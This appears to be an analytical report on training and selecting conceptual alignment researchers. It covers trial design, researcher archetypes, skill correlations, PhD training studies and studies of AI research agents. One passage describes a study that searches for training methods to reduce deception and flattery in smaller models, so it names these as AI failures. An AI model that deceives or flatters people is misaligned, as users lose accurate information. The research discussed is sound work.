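| Formalization | Turn a one-page argument into assumptions and a claim to prove | Expert ratings |
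| Producing proposals | Suggest methods for an unfamiliar toy problem | Check against a hidden set of counterexamples |
| Critique | Find the flaws planted in three proposals | Answer key |
| Extending arguments | Work out what follows when one premise changes | Answer key |
| Research taste | Predict which of two unpublished ideas survived criticism | Known outcome |
| Writing | Explain a difficult idea to a stranger | The stranger's answers to questions about it |

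Each task needs three versions of similar difficulty, and organisers should vary the order in which people get them. Raters should not know who wrote an answer, when they wrote it, or whether they won a place. Different raters should score each component, so that a strong critique doesn't raise the same person's score for framing.

Testing on this scale is feasible. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test that 393 applicants took in 2026. MATS flagged 24 of them for misusing AI tools, and their average score was about the same as that of the top group of honest applicants. The trial would therefore need to supervise its tests or interview people about their answers.

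To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, the trial needs about 64 people in each group. The standard approximation is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5², or about 63, and a small correction raises it to 64. Here 1.96 corresponds to accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Several complications raise the number:

| Situation | People per group |
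|---|---|
| Effect of 0.5, one reliable test | 64 |
| The same, but 20% drop out within the year | 80 |
| Eight components, with a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms | 105 |
| True effect of 0.5, but ratings with a reliability of 0.5 | 127 |
| Effect of 0.3, one reliable test | 176 |

Testing people before the draw can lower the basic requirement. If their first scores correlate at 0.6 with their later ones, adjusting for the first scores reduces it from 64 to about 41. Averaging several raters' scores also helps, because it makes the ratings more reliable.

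No theory programme could recruit 128 people in one round for a trial that assigns places by lot. MATS has the largest pool. According to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 687 people chose theory as at least one of their tracks for summer 2026. Of these, 229 reached the final stage, mentors ranked 75, and 36 received offers. If MATS drew lots for 20 places among the 40 people closest to the cut-off, it would need four rounds to reach 128. Many of these applicants also chose other tracks, so the number who would do theory is probably smaller. Iliad could assign eight of its 16 places by lot among 16 applicants. It would then need eight courses, or about 16 months if it keeps running one every two months.

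Some applicants who lose the draw will join another programme or study on their own. The trial would then compare MATS or Iliad with whatever applicants do instead. Funders need that comparison, but it would understate how much training helps compared with none. Organisers should record what these applicants do and pay them to return for the tests. Promising them a later place would bring more back, but might also encourage them to wait instead of finding other training.

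The one-year test would show whether any gain lasts. Raters could also check whether it transfers to research by judging what each person wrote during the year, without knowing who had won a place. The results would apply to people near the cut-off, who might benefit more or less than the strongest applicants. A trial with 64 people per group would have a margin of error of about 0.35 standard deviations either way, so finding no effect would not rule out a modest benefit.

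A programme the size of AFFINE could start with a simpler experiment that turns nobody away. Organisers would randomly assign fifteen participants to practise critique in the first week and fifteen to practise framing, test everyone on both skills, and then swap the groups. With one seminar, they could reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more, but they could pool the results of several.

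## Whether the parts are separate abilities

Teaching critique one week and framing the next makes sense only if people can improve at one without the other. People who recruit alignment researchers already treat the skills as separate, because they look for different people to do different parts of the work. But recruiters might do this even if all the parts drew on one general ability and people differed only in training and interests.

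### Teams and archetypes

Wentworth gave each of his teams a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator" because he finds it hard to recruit people with even two of these skills. In *MATS Models* he also gives two reasons that would apply even if every member were equally good at everything. First, there are far too many possible theories to test one by one, so theorists need experiments to rule most of them out, and experimentalists need theory to know where to look. Second, he thinks that only about three people can actively work on the same thing at once, and that in a larger group someone usually ends up watching. Only his remark about recruiting is evidence that the skills are separate, and it is one person's impression.

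MATS arrived at a similar division by asking more people. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people in AI safety, including senior researchers, funders and heads of organisations. They described three archetypes:

- Connectors link theory to current experiments, and choose what to work on using their own high-level ideas. Paul Christiano is one example.
- Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, as Neel Nanda and Chris Olah do.
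- Amplifiers understand the technical work but contribute most as managers and communicators.

The interviewees thought people develop into these roles in different ways. Someone with proven technical ability can become a useful Iterator fairly quickly if they have a problem to solve and a community to support them. Amplifiers mostly learn on the job, often outside AI safety. Connectors take much longer, because they improve at reasoning about AI safety only by doing it. They need to read widely and debate regularly with other experts, and may produce little while they learn.

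Some observations from the same interviews fit less well with the idea that different routes reflect different skills. As yams and colleagues acknowledge, researchers' abilities tend to converge with experience, and many senior people don't fit neatly into one archetype. They also think experienced Iterators often do well in Connector roles. Both archetypes have research taste, which Connectors develop mainly through argument and Iterators mainly through experiments. The archetypes may therefore describe the order in which people acquire skills more than lasting differences in ability.

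### What employers want

In 2024, employers' preferences depended on their size and type:

| Type of work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

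Few organisations wanted another Connector. Most small organisations exist to pursue the ideas of a founder who is already one. One interviewee also complained that many "idea guys" don't have very good ideas.

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over routine experimental work. Demand for Amplifiers was growing, especially in governance. Commenting on the findings, MATS said the archetypes had held up fairly well, but that AI companies were starting to look for a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with exceptional taste.

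These preferences can help someone plan a career, but they are weak evidence about ability. A commenter on the 2024 findings compared asking organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An employer can also want a combination of skills that few people have, or have no use for a common one.

### One ability underneath?

Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In a varied set of tests, a single general factor typically accounts for 40–50% of the differences in people's scores. The components of conceptual research are all mentally demanding, so we should expect ability in them to correlate too.

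Some people yams and colleagues interviewed went further, and thought a measure of general intelligence would be enough to identify a promising Connector, or that scores on a programming test would carry over to reasoning about AI safety. Few interviewees agreed. Most thought the reliable method was for several experts to talk with the person at length, usually over weeks. MATS later analyzed its own applicants and found that the programming test did not predict how well participants did in the program, which also counts somewhat against the claim about programming scores.

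In *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?*, Wentworth argues that much expertise may consist of keeping track of some extra information while doing something else. For example, a machine operator keeps estimating the machine's internal state, and a good conversationalist keeps estimating how engaged the other person is. According to "MATS Models", all the skills in his workshops involve this kind of tracking.

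One workshop trains the habit directly by having participants read through a computer program and estimate how long each part will take to run, assuming a billion processor cycles per second. For example, a loop that repeats 100 million times and uses ten cycles each time should take about a second. Participants then run the program to check their estimates. A facilitator who keeps track of what the speaker is picturing does something similar, as does someone working on a conjecture who tracks which parts of an example can vary.

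If this were a single ability, teachers could train it on tasks with fast feedback, such as predicting running times, and expect people to become better facilitators as well. But tasks that fit the same description can require different skills. The abacus masters' memory for digits did not extend to letters. Similarly, a programmer might always know how long a loop will take but never notice that a colleague has stopped following the discussion. Wentworth reports no test of whether people trained only on running times become better facilitators than an untrained group.

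Even a strong general factor would not show that there is only one ability. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that many small, unrelated abilities can produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 100 such abilities, and each task uses a random 50. Any two tasks will share about 25, so people's scores on them will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Critique might overlap with proposal writing because both require imagining unusual cases, and with distillation because both require noticing ambiguous words.

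If Thomson's explanation applies to research, the view that research is a bundle of skills and the view that it has a common factor are both partly right. Practice in imagining unusual cases would then improve both critique and proposals, but might not improve someone's prose.

### When excellence in two skills is rare

Few people are excellent at two things, even when those things are closely related, so Wentworth's trouble finding people with two skills doesn't show that the skills are unrelated. Suppose that "strong" means in the top tenth of the population and that scores on each skill follow a bell curve.

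| Correlation between skills | Strong in two skills | Strong in all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 5.6% | 4.1% |

If the correlation between theory and writing skill were 0.8, a recruiter who found 100 strong theorists could expect about 44 of them not to be strong writers. If "strong" meant the top 1%, that number would rise to about 62. After meeting so many strong theorists who write less well, the recruiter could easily conclude that theory and writing have little to do with each other.

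The recruiter could also use the table to check whether the two skills are related. Among strong theorists, 10% would be strong writers if the skills were unrelated, compared with 56% if they correlated at 0.8. A recruiter who recorded how many strong theorists were also strong writers could distinguish these two cases after seeing a few dozen theorists. Wentworth gives no such count.

### When the tests are noisy

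Noisy tests also make related skills look more separate than they are. If a critique test had a reliability of 0.5 and a taste test had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 between the two skills would appear as about 0.44.

Researchers who know the reliabilities can reverse this by dividing 0.44 by √(0.5 × 0.6), which brings the estimate back to 0.8, but the correction also widens the confidence interval. With 30 people, the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.69 before the correction and from 0.17 to 1.26 after it. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the study has ruled out very little. With 300 people, far more than any theory programme takes at once, the corrected interval would be about 0.63 to 0.96, even if the researchers knew the reliabilities exactly.

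Using the same rater for every skill causes the opposite error. The overall impression that dominated MATS mentors' ratings could reflect a general ability, or mentors who like someone's work may rate everything about that person highly. The hiring managers in the 2025 interviews wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each participant's taste, speed, communication and independence. That would help with hiring, but four scores from a single mentor could not show whether the qualities are separate.

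### When we see only the people who got in

Several employers in the 2024 interviews wanted an Amplifier who also had strong vision and research taste. They noticed that these qualities seemed "anticorrelated" with collaborative skills such as compromise. Selection could produce this impression even if vision and compromise were unrelated.

Suppose employers score applicants from 1 to 5 on each quality, every combination is equally common, and anyone with a total of at least 8 gets a job.

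| Vision | Compromise scores of those hired | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |

Among the people hired, those with more vision are worse at compromise. This results from the hiring, not from a trade-off between the two abilities. Applicants with little vision had to be excellent at compromise to be hired, while those with a lot of vision did not.

Hiring people by their total score can greatly distort the correlation between two skills. If two unrelated skills follow bell curves and employers take the top tenth by total score, the skills will correlate at about −0.71 among those hired. A true correlation of 0.5 would become −0.33, and one of 0.8 would fall to about 0.21.

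The conflict may still be real, since people with firm views about strategy may well find compromise harder than people with no view to give up. An employer could find out more by scoring all applicants, including those it rejects. If visionary applicants are no worse at compromise than the others, the employer's selection probably created the pattern. If they are worse, the conflict may be real, although applicants also selected themselves by applying. Selection of this kind also affects long-term studies of gifted students.

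### AI systems with uneven abilities

AI systems provide another way to look for separate abilities, and in 2026 some of them became very good at proving theorems. In May, according to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, a general-purpose reasoning model disproved a long-standing belief about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. On 6 October the company released 722 papers covering 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the claimed success rate was about 9%. Of the groups, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

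The models seem weaker at explaining their proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports mathematicians' complaints that AI companies are releasing papers people can barely understand. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not match the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The results are also weak evidence about framing or taste, since OpenAI gave the model its problems.

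Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested more of the research process. They took the main questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and allowed it six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

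The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas. AI reviewers also found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised. But the agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They abandoned ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and neither started again with a new approach. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Reviewers found both papers hard to read.

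The agents seemed good at proposals but poor at taste and writing. Whether they were good at critique is unclear, because their own reviewer never accepted a draft and might simply reject everything. Kirgis and colleagues had complete logs of the agents' work, which nobody has for a human researcher, but they still couldn't agree on whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement, or got locked into their early conclusions.

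There were only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already reached their own answers to both questions. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, but newer systems may do better.

Opus 4.8 did much better when it could measure its progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and flattery in smaller models. Each team had up to 48 hours to train a model, see its scores on several benchmarks, and try again. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for the same benchmarks.

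The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which researchers had submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Starting from a researcher's idea did not help the agents. Their methods also varied little, and in the work on flattery, 98% belonged to one family.

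In both studies, the model had to propose methods, run experiments and decide what to try next. Chen and colleagues' agents could see from a benchmark score which ideas had worked, so they could succeed without being able to pick good ideas in advance. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such score. The model's performance therefore seems to depend less on which part of the research it is doing than on whether something outside the model can check the result. This fits the distinction Bowkis and colleagues draw between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Chen and colleagues expect the same limit, and name eliciting latent knowledge as a task much harder to supervise than theirs.

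### Why people may differ from machines

A gap between two skills in one system is also different from a low correlation between them across many individuals. Almost everyone walks better than they juggle, but the best walkers could still be the best jugglers. An AI that proves theorems well but explains them badly is evidence that the first skill doesn't guarantee the second. To estimate the correlation, researchers would need to score many systems on both skills. Those scores might correlate strongly just because developers who spend more on training tend to get models that are better at most things.

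An AI's profile also depends on how its developers trained it. They can give a model millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, but far fewer examples of well-chosen research questions. People usually learn to argue, write and judge ideas over the same years, often from the same teachers, so these skills could be more closely linked in people than in AIs.

Finally, machines can make up for being bad at choosing ideas by trying many more than a person could. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour each, so a team could afford to try 150 methods and keep the best. A theorist who can develop only one or two ideas a year has to choose them well.

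## Aptitude, short courses and long immersion

Researchers who choose their problems well have usually worked on them for years, and people MATS interviewed thought Connectors need those years to develop. Long immersion may have taught these researchers to choose well, they may have been unusually able from the start, or most of the people who chose less well may have left the field. Nobody has followed alignment researchers closely enough to separate these explanations, so the best evidence comes from studies of science PhD students, gifted children, musicians and athletes.

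### Boot camps for PhD students

Many American universities offer new biology PhD students a short course in research skills. Boot camps last from two days to two weeks, and summer bridge programmes last four to eight weeks, about as long as AFFINE or the Iliad Intensive. Students tend to like these courses. In *Biosciences Proposal Bootcamp*, 96% of participants who answered a survey said the course had improved their research proposals.

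Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, looked at students' work instead of their opinions. They followed 294 life-science PhD students at 53 universities for two years, 48 of whom had attended a boot camp or bridge programme. Before starting the PhD and at the end of each year, students submitted a proposal or report they had written alone. Two biologists, without knowing who wrote each text, scored it on each skill as 0 (not addressed), 1 (novice), 2 (intermediate) or 3 (proficient). The study also counted publications and asked students how well they fitted into their departments.

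Feldon and colleagues made 115 comparisons, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Before the correction, two or four reached the usual 5% threshold, depending on which background factors they adjusted for, and all of these favoured students who had not attended a course. Chance alone would produce about six results that reach that threshold, in either direction.

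The study could still have missed a modest benefit. On a single measure, comparing 48 people with 246 will usually detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. If only one of the 115 measures truly differed, the correction would raise the difference needed for detection to about 0.7.

Word (2017) objected in *When Do Workshops Work?*, on behalf of people who run short courses, that the 48 students had attended programmes with different aims, so a gain from one kind of course could disappear in the average. Feldon and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. Twenty-one of the 48 reported training in academic writing. If that training improved their writing by 0.5 standard deviations, the average for all 48 would rise by only 0.22, about half of what the study could reliably detect.

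Word also pointed out that everyone in the study went on to receive PhD training. A boot camp could have given students a head start that the others made up within a year. The result is therefore weaker evidence about alignment, where someone who finishes a four-week course may receive no further teaching.

Word's evidence that short courses work is weaker than her criticism. In a survey of people who had taken two-day computing workshops, 77% of respondents felt more confident with the tools. But people are often poor judges of their own research skills. *Faculty mentors’, graduate students’, and performance-based assessments of students’ research skill development* (Feldon, Maher and colleagues, 2014) compared students' views of their skills with their mentors' views, and found that students and mentors mostly named different strengths and weaknesses.

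Both sides agree that people learn more when the same material is spread over a longer period. Feldon and colleagues cite an experience with first-year statistics students, who did better after a six-month course than after an eight-week course with the same content. Learners often believe the opposite, perhaps because they mistake intensity for learning, which is another reason to give little weight to participants' high ratings of AFFINE. Iliad's four weeks of teaching could be spread over 20 weeks, at one day a week, although this would be harder for students who have to travel.

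### Which skills grow first?

Feldon and colleagues suggest that boot camps may also teach skills in the wrong order. They draw on *Performance-based assessment of graduate student research skills*, a 2013 study in which Timmerman, Feldon and colleagues scored research proposals by 100 master's and doctoral students in autumn and again in spring. At least two raters scored each proposal from 0 to 3 on each of ten criteria. About half the students had no more than two semesters of research experience.

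Five of the criteria concern data and experiments. The other five bear some resemblance to components of conceptual research:

| Criterion | Nearest component | Who improved over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Context: why the question matters to the field | Problem framing | Less experienced students |
| Hypotheses: clear, plausible and testable aims | Problem framing and formalization | Less experienced students |
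| Primary literature: earlier work and the gaps in it | Knowing and extending arguments | Less experienced students |
| Conclusions: a logical chain from question to answer | Building an argument | More experienced students |
| Limitations: other explanations and remaining doubts | Critique of one's own work | Neither group |

The criterion for hypotheses also covers mathematical conjectures, so it is fairly close to what Wentworth's conjecture workshop is meant to teach. None of the ten criteria measures deconfusion or research taste.

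Timmerman and colleagues conclude that students probably learn to use the literature and pose testable questions before they learn to analyse data and draw conclusions. Within a single proposal, the score for using literature also tended to be higher than other scores. The researchers suggest that some early skills may be thresholds, which a student must master before later skills can develop.

The evidence for this order is fairly weak. Six of the 20 tests (ten criteria in each of two groups) showed significant gains. Only the less experienced students' gains in using literature and in analysing data remain significant under the correction that Feldon and colleagues later used for boot camps, and data analysis is supposed to be one of the later skills.

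Timmerman and colleagues also acknowledge that their data are correlational. A better test of a threshold is whether scores on one skill predict later gains in others. *Detecting threshold concepts through Bayesian knowledge* uses this test. If reading is a threshold for conceptual research, a course should teach newcomers the standard arguments before asking them for proposals. That may conflict with the evidence that students learn more from an explanation after trying the problem themselves.

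### Four years in a laboratory

*Postdocs’ Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students’ Skill Development* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2019) reports a four-year study of the same cohort of biologists. The researchers analysed 297 students, scoring 12 skills in a new piece of writing from each student every year. About 35% of students improved steadily, and 13% got worse and then better. The other half stayed at a low level or declined.

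So four years of full-time research do not reliably improve these scores. Some of the declines may come from comparing a rushed draft in year four with a careful one in year one, but it would be hard to explain half the sample this way.

The results also bear on whether research skills are separate. Feldon and colleagues grouped students with similar score profiles and found that the groups scored high, medium or low on nearly every skill, with no group that was good at hypotheses and another that was good at conclusions. This favours a general ability, though the pattern could also arise because the same raters scored every skill from the same document.

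Students had 4.2 times the odds of improving steadily in laboratories where postdocs (researchers who have recently finished a PhD) took an active part in discussions (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 11.1). The paper describes these students as about four times as likely to improve, but this treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of students improved in laboratories without active postdocs, an odds ratio of 4.2 would mean that about 51% improved in the others, which is roughly two and a half times the rate.

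Neither simply having postdocs in the laboratory nor anything the students reported about their supervisors made a detectable difference. The result for supervisors is compatible with the evidence that students of future prizewinners do well, because most supervisors presumably join laboratory discussions, leaving few laboratories where they don't for comparison. It also fits *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities*, in which 26 of 32 students learned their techniques mainly from postdocs or more senior students.

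An active postdoc may teach newcomers by criticizing their ideas, but it is also possible that lively laboratories attract better students or have more money. Feldon and colleagues also tested 78 possible predictors, so the few that stood out probably look stronger than they are. An alignment programme could test the first explanation cheaply by randomly assigning some newcomers to a weekly discussion with someone two or three years ahead of them.

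### Test scores at the age of twelve

Aptitude here means the ability a person brings to training, however they acquired it. Wai and Brown (2021) stress in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* that education can change aptitudes, so a high score at age twelve may partly reflect good teaching at age eight.

The best long-term evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which gave American children the SAT, a university entrance exam, before they turned 13. At that age, the exam is hard enough to distinguish between very able children who would nearly all get top marks at 17. *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, 2007) traced what 2,409 children in the top 1% had achieved about 25 years later. Between them they had 817 patents and 93 books, mostly novels.

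Park separated each child's level (the sum of their maths and verbal scores) from their tilt (the difference between the two).

| Later achievement | Average maths score | Average verbal score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | 626 | 471 | 1,097 |
| Novel or other literary work | 561 | 567 | 1,128 |

The two groups' sums are close, and both groups scored higher overall than the rest of the sample, but their tilts differed by 1.67 standard deviations. Overall score therefore helped predict whether someone would produce something notable, and tilt helped predict the field. Conceptual alignment research needs both mathematics and careful prose, so tilt might affect whether someone is drawn to formalization or to deconfusion. That is only a guess, and tilt could reflect what a child enjoys as much as what they could learn to do.

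Aptitude also seems to matter among people with the same qualifications. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) grouped 1,586 members of the study by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. In each group, those with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Wai and Brown found little consistent evidence for the common belief that extra ability stops helping above some level.

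These differences between groups are much less useful for predicting what an individual will achieve. Only about 7% of Park's sample had a patent, so predicting that a given child in the top 1% would never get one would usually be correct.

### Predicting success among people already selected

Most applicants to a programme have done well at school and university, and aptitude tests predict research quality less well in a group like this. Suppose aptitude correlates at 0.5 with research quality in the whole population. If a programme takes the top 10% by aptitude, the correlation among the people it accepts falls to about 0.23, because they differ less in aptitude. A given difference in aptitude matters as much as before, but other differences account for a larger share of the variation in research quality.

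Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones (2001) combined data on more than 82,000 students who had taken the Graduate Record Examinations, the usual admission tests for American graduate schools. After adjusting for selection, they found that scores correlated with graduate grades at about 0.3 to 0.4. The correlation with research productivity was only about 0.1 for the general tests and 0.2 for tests in the student's own subject. Wai and Brown report a similar correlation, 0.19, between cognitive ability and creative achievement in science.

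With a correlation of 0.2, the higher scorer is the more productive researcher in about 56% of pairs. That is useful to a university choosing among thousands of applicants but of little help to a mentor choosing between two. The subject tests were better predictors than the general ones, which is a reason for alignment programmes to test applicants on something close to the work.

### How much does practice explain?

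The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson argued that people reach the top of their field mainly through deliberate practice, meaning exercises designed to improve specific parts of their performance. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) tested this claim by combining the results of 88 studies.

| Field | Share of differences in performance explained by practice |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
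| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | Less than 1% |

A later correction changed these figures by no more than a couple of percentage points. The professions included selling insurance, programming and refereeing football matches, which are not much like research. Practice explained more of the variation in performance in predictable activities, such as running, than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft.

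Practice can be necessary even when it explains little of the difference between people. Nearly every adult reader needed hundreds of hours of practice, but if they all had the same number, hours would explain none of the differences in how well they read. The same problem arises at the top of a field. In a later analysis of sport, Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick (2016) found that practice explained 18% of the differences in performance overall but only 1% among elite athletes.

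Ericsson replied that the 2014 analysis had counted many activities that are not deliberate practice. In his view, practice is deliberate only when a teacher designs the task for the individual, who then repeats it with immediate feedback. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) reanalysed only the studies they thought came close enough to this definition. In those studies, practice explained 29% of the differences, or 61% after they corrected for measurement error.

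That correction more than doubles the result, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how inaccurate one thinks people's reports of their practice are. Macnamara and colleagues had also found that practice explained 20% of the differences when researchers interviewed people about their past and only 5% when people kept a log, possibly because successful people remember practising more than they did. Macnamara and colleagues also objected that Ericsson had previously cited some of the studies he now excluded. When Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated Ericsson's best-known study, on violinists, practice explained 26% of the differences instead of the 48% implied by the original. The best violinists had practised no more than the good ones.

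I think the evidence favors Macnamara's side, which holds that practice leaves much of the difference between experts unexplained. But Ericsson's definition of deliberate practice is useful for alignment, because it shows how little of it conceptual researchers get. A person who spends two years thinking about agency may never repeat a task or find out whether they did it well. Breaking old ELK proposals comes closer, because a person can do it repeatedly and check their answers against the flaws ARC has published.

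### What long immersion might supply

If immersion does help, there are at least three ways it could do so, and they lead to different advice.

Immersion could give people many cases to learn from. Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Strong players did far better than beginners with positions from real games, but lost most of their advantage when the pieces were placed at random. They had apparently learned many common arrangements. Similarly, someone who has seen 40 proposals fail because the human feedback was consistent with two different goals may immediately recognize the problem in the next one.

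Another possibility is that people in a research community meet critics every week, so they find out about their mistakes sooner and learn which objections to raise against their own ideas. The results on active postdocs fit this explanation.

Or immersion may simply give rare combinations of ideas more time to occur. Suppose a researcher has a constant 3% chance each month of connecting two ideas in an important way. The chance of doing so at least once is 9% after three months and 52% after two years. The researcher could therefore have nothing to show at three months and a discovery at two years without having become more skilled. In *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact*, students in a two-year programme had more publications than students in a one-year programme. The extra time alone could explain the extra publications, though the two-year students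 also got higher ratings for their research skills.

Oesterheld's six months of work on bargaining before he thought of surrogate goals fit all three explanations. To tell them apart, we need situations where they predict different things:

| Situation | If cases matter most | If critics matter most | If time matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer spends two months alone studying 300 broken proposals | Judges new proposals much better | Improves little | Improves little |
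| A researcher works for two years without colleagues | Improves if there are cases to study | Improves little | Has good ideas at the same rate throughout |
| An experienced researcher moves to an unrelated problem | Loses much of the advantage | Keeps the habit of self-criticism | Has no advantage to lose |

The explanations can also work together. A researcher who knows 20 ideas can pair them in 190 ways, and one who knows 40 can pair them in 780 ways. If every pair had the same small chance of being useful, doubling the number of ideas would make finding a useful pair about four times as likely. So if a researcher's good ideas came faster over time, that would be evidence against time alone as the explanation, but it would not show whether cases, critics or a larger stock of ideas was responsible.

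An experiment could give one group of newcomers a library of cases, another a weekly meeting with an experienced critic, and a third only a salary and time to think. After six months, all three groups would try to find flaws in unfamiliar proposals. Counting important new ideas would be a less reliable measure. If each group had 64 people, and each person had a 3% chance of such an idea each month, we would expect only about 12 ideas per group over the six months, and luck could easily make that eight or 16.

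### When the weaker researchers leave

Dropout can make immersion look effective even if nobody learns anything. Suppose 100 people start conceptual research. Twenty do work rated 8 out of 10, the other 80 do work rated 4, and nobody improves. Each year, half of the weaker researchers leave and all the strong ones stay.

| Years since starting | Strong researchers | Weaker researchers | Average quality |
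|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 6.7 |

A survey would find that people with three years' experience do much better work than newcomers. Comparing the 30 who remain with their own earlier work avoids mistaking this difference for improvement, because they averaged 6.7 at the start too.

If people leave because they aren't improving, the gains of those who stay overstate what a new group will gain on average. Suppose half of the newcomers gain one point a year, and the other half gain nothing and leave. After three years, the people who remain have each gained three points. But a funder who expects the same from the next group will be disappointed, because the average gain would be only 1.5 points even if everyone stayed.

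Feldon and colleagues' four-year study may have this problem. Scores were missing for 31% of students in the first year and 57% in the fourth. A statistical check found no clear sign that the missing scores followed a pattern, but it could use only the data that students had provided. Dropout can also hide a benefit. The boot camp study left out 23 students who had quit their PhDs. If boot camps help struggling students stay, more of those students will be among the remaining participants, which will lower the group's average score.

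The safest approach is to follow everyone who applied, including those who were turned away or later quit. Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019) came close to this in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, a study of 3,075 medical graduates who applied for research training at the US National Institutes of Health during the Vietnam War. They compared doctors who attended with similar applicants who passed the first round of selection but did not get in. Those who attended were about twice as likely to go into research-focused jobs and published more over their careers. A good first job and well-connected colleagues could have contributed to the higher publication count, along with anything they learned in the training.
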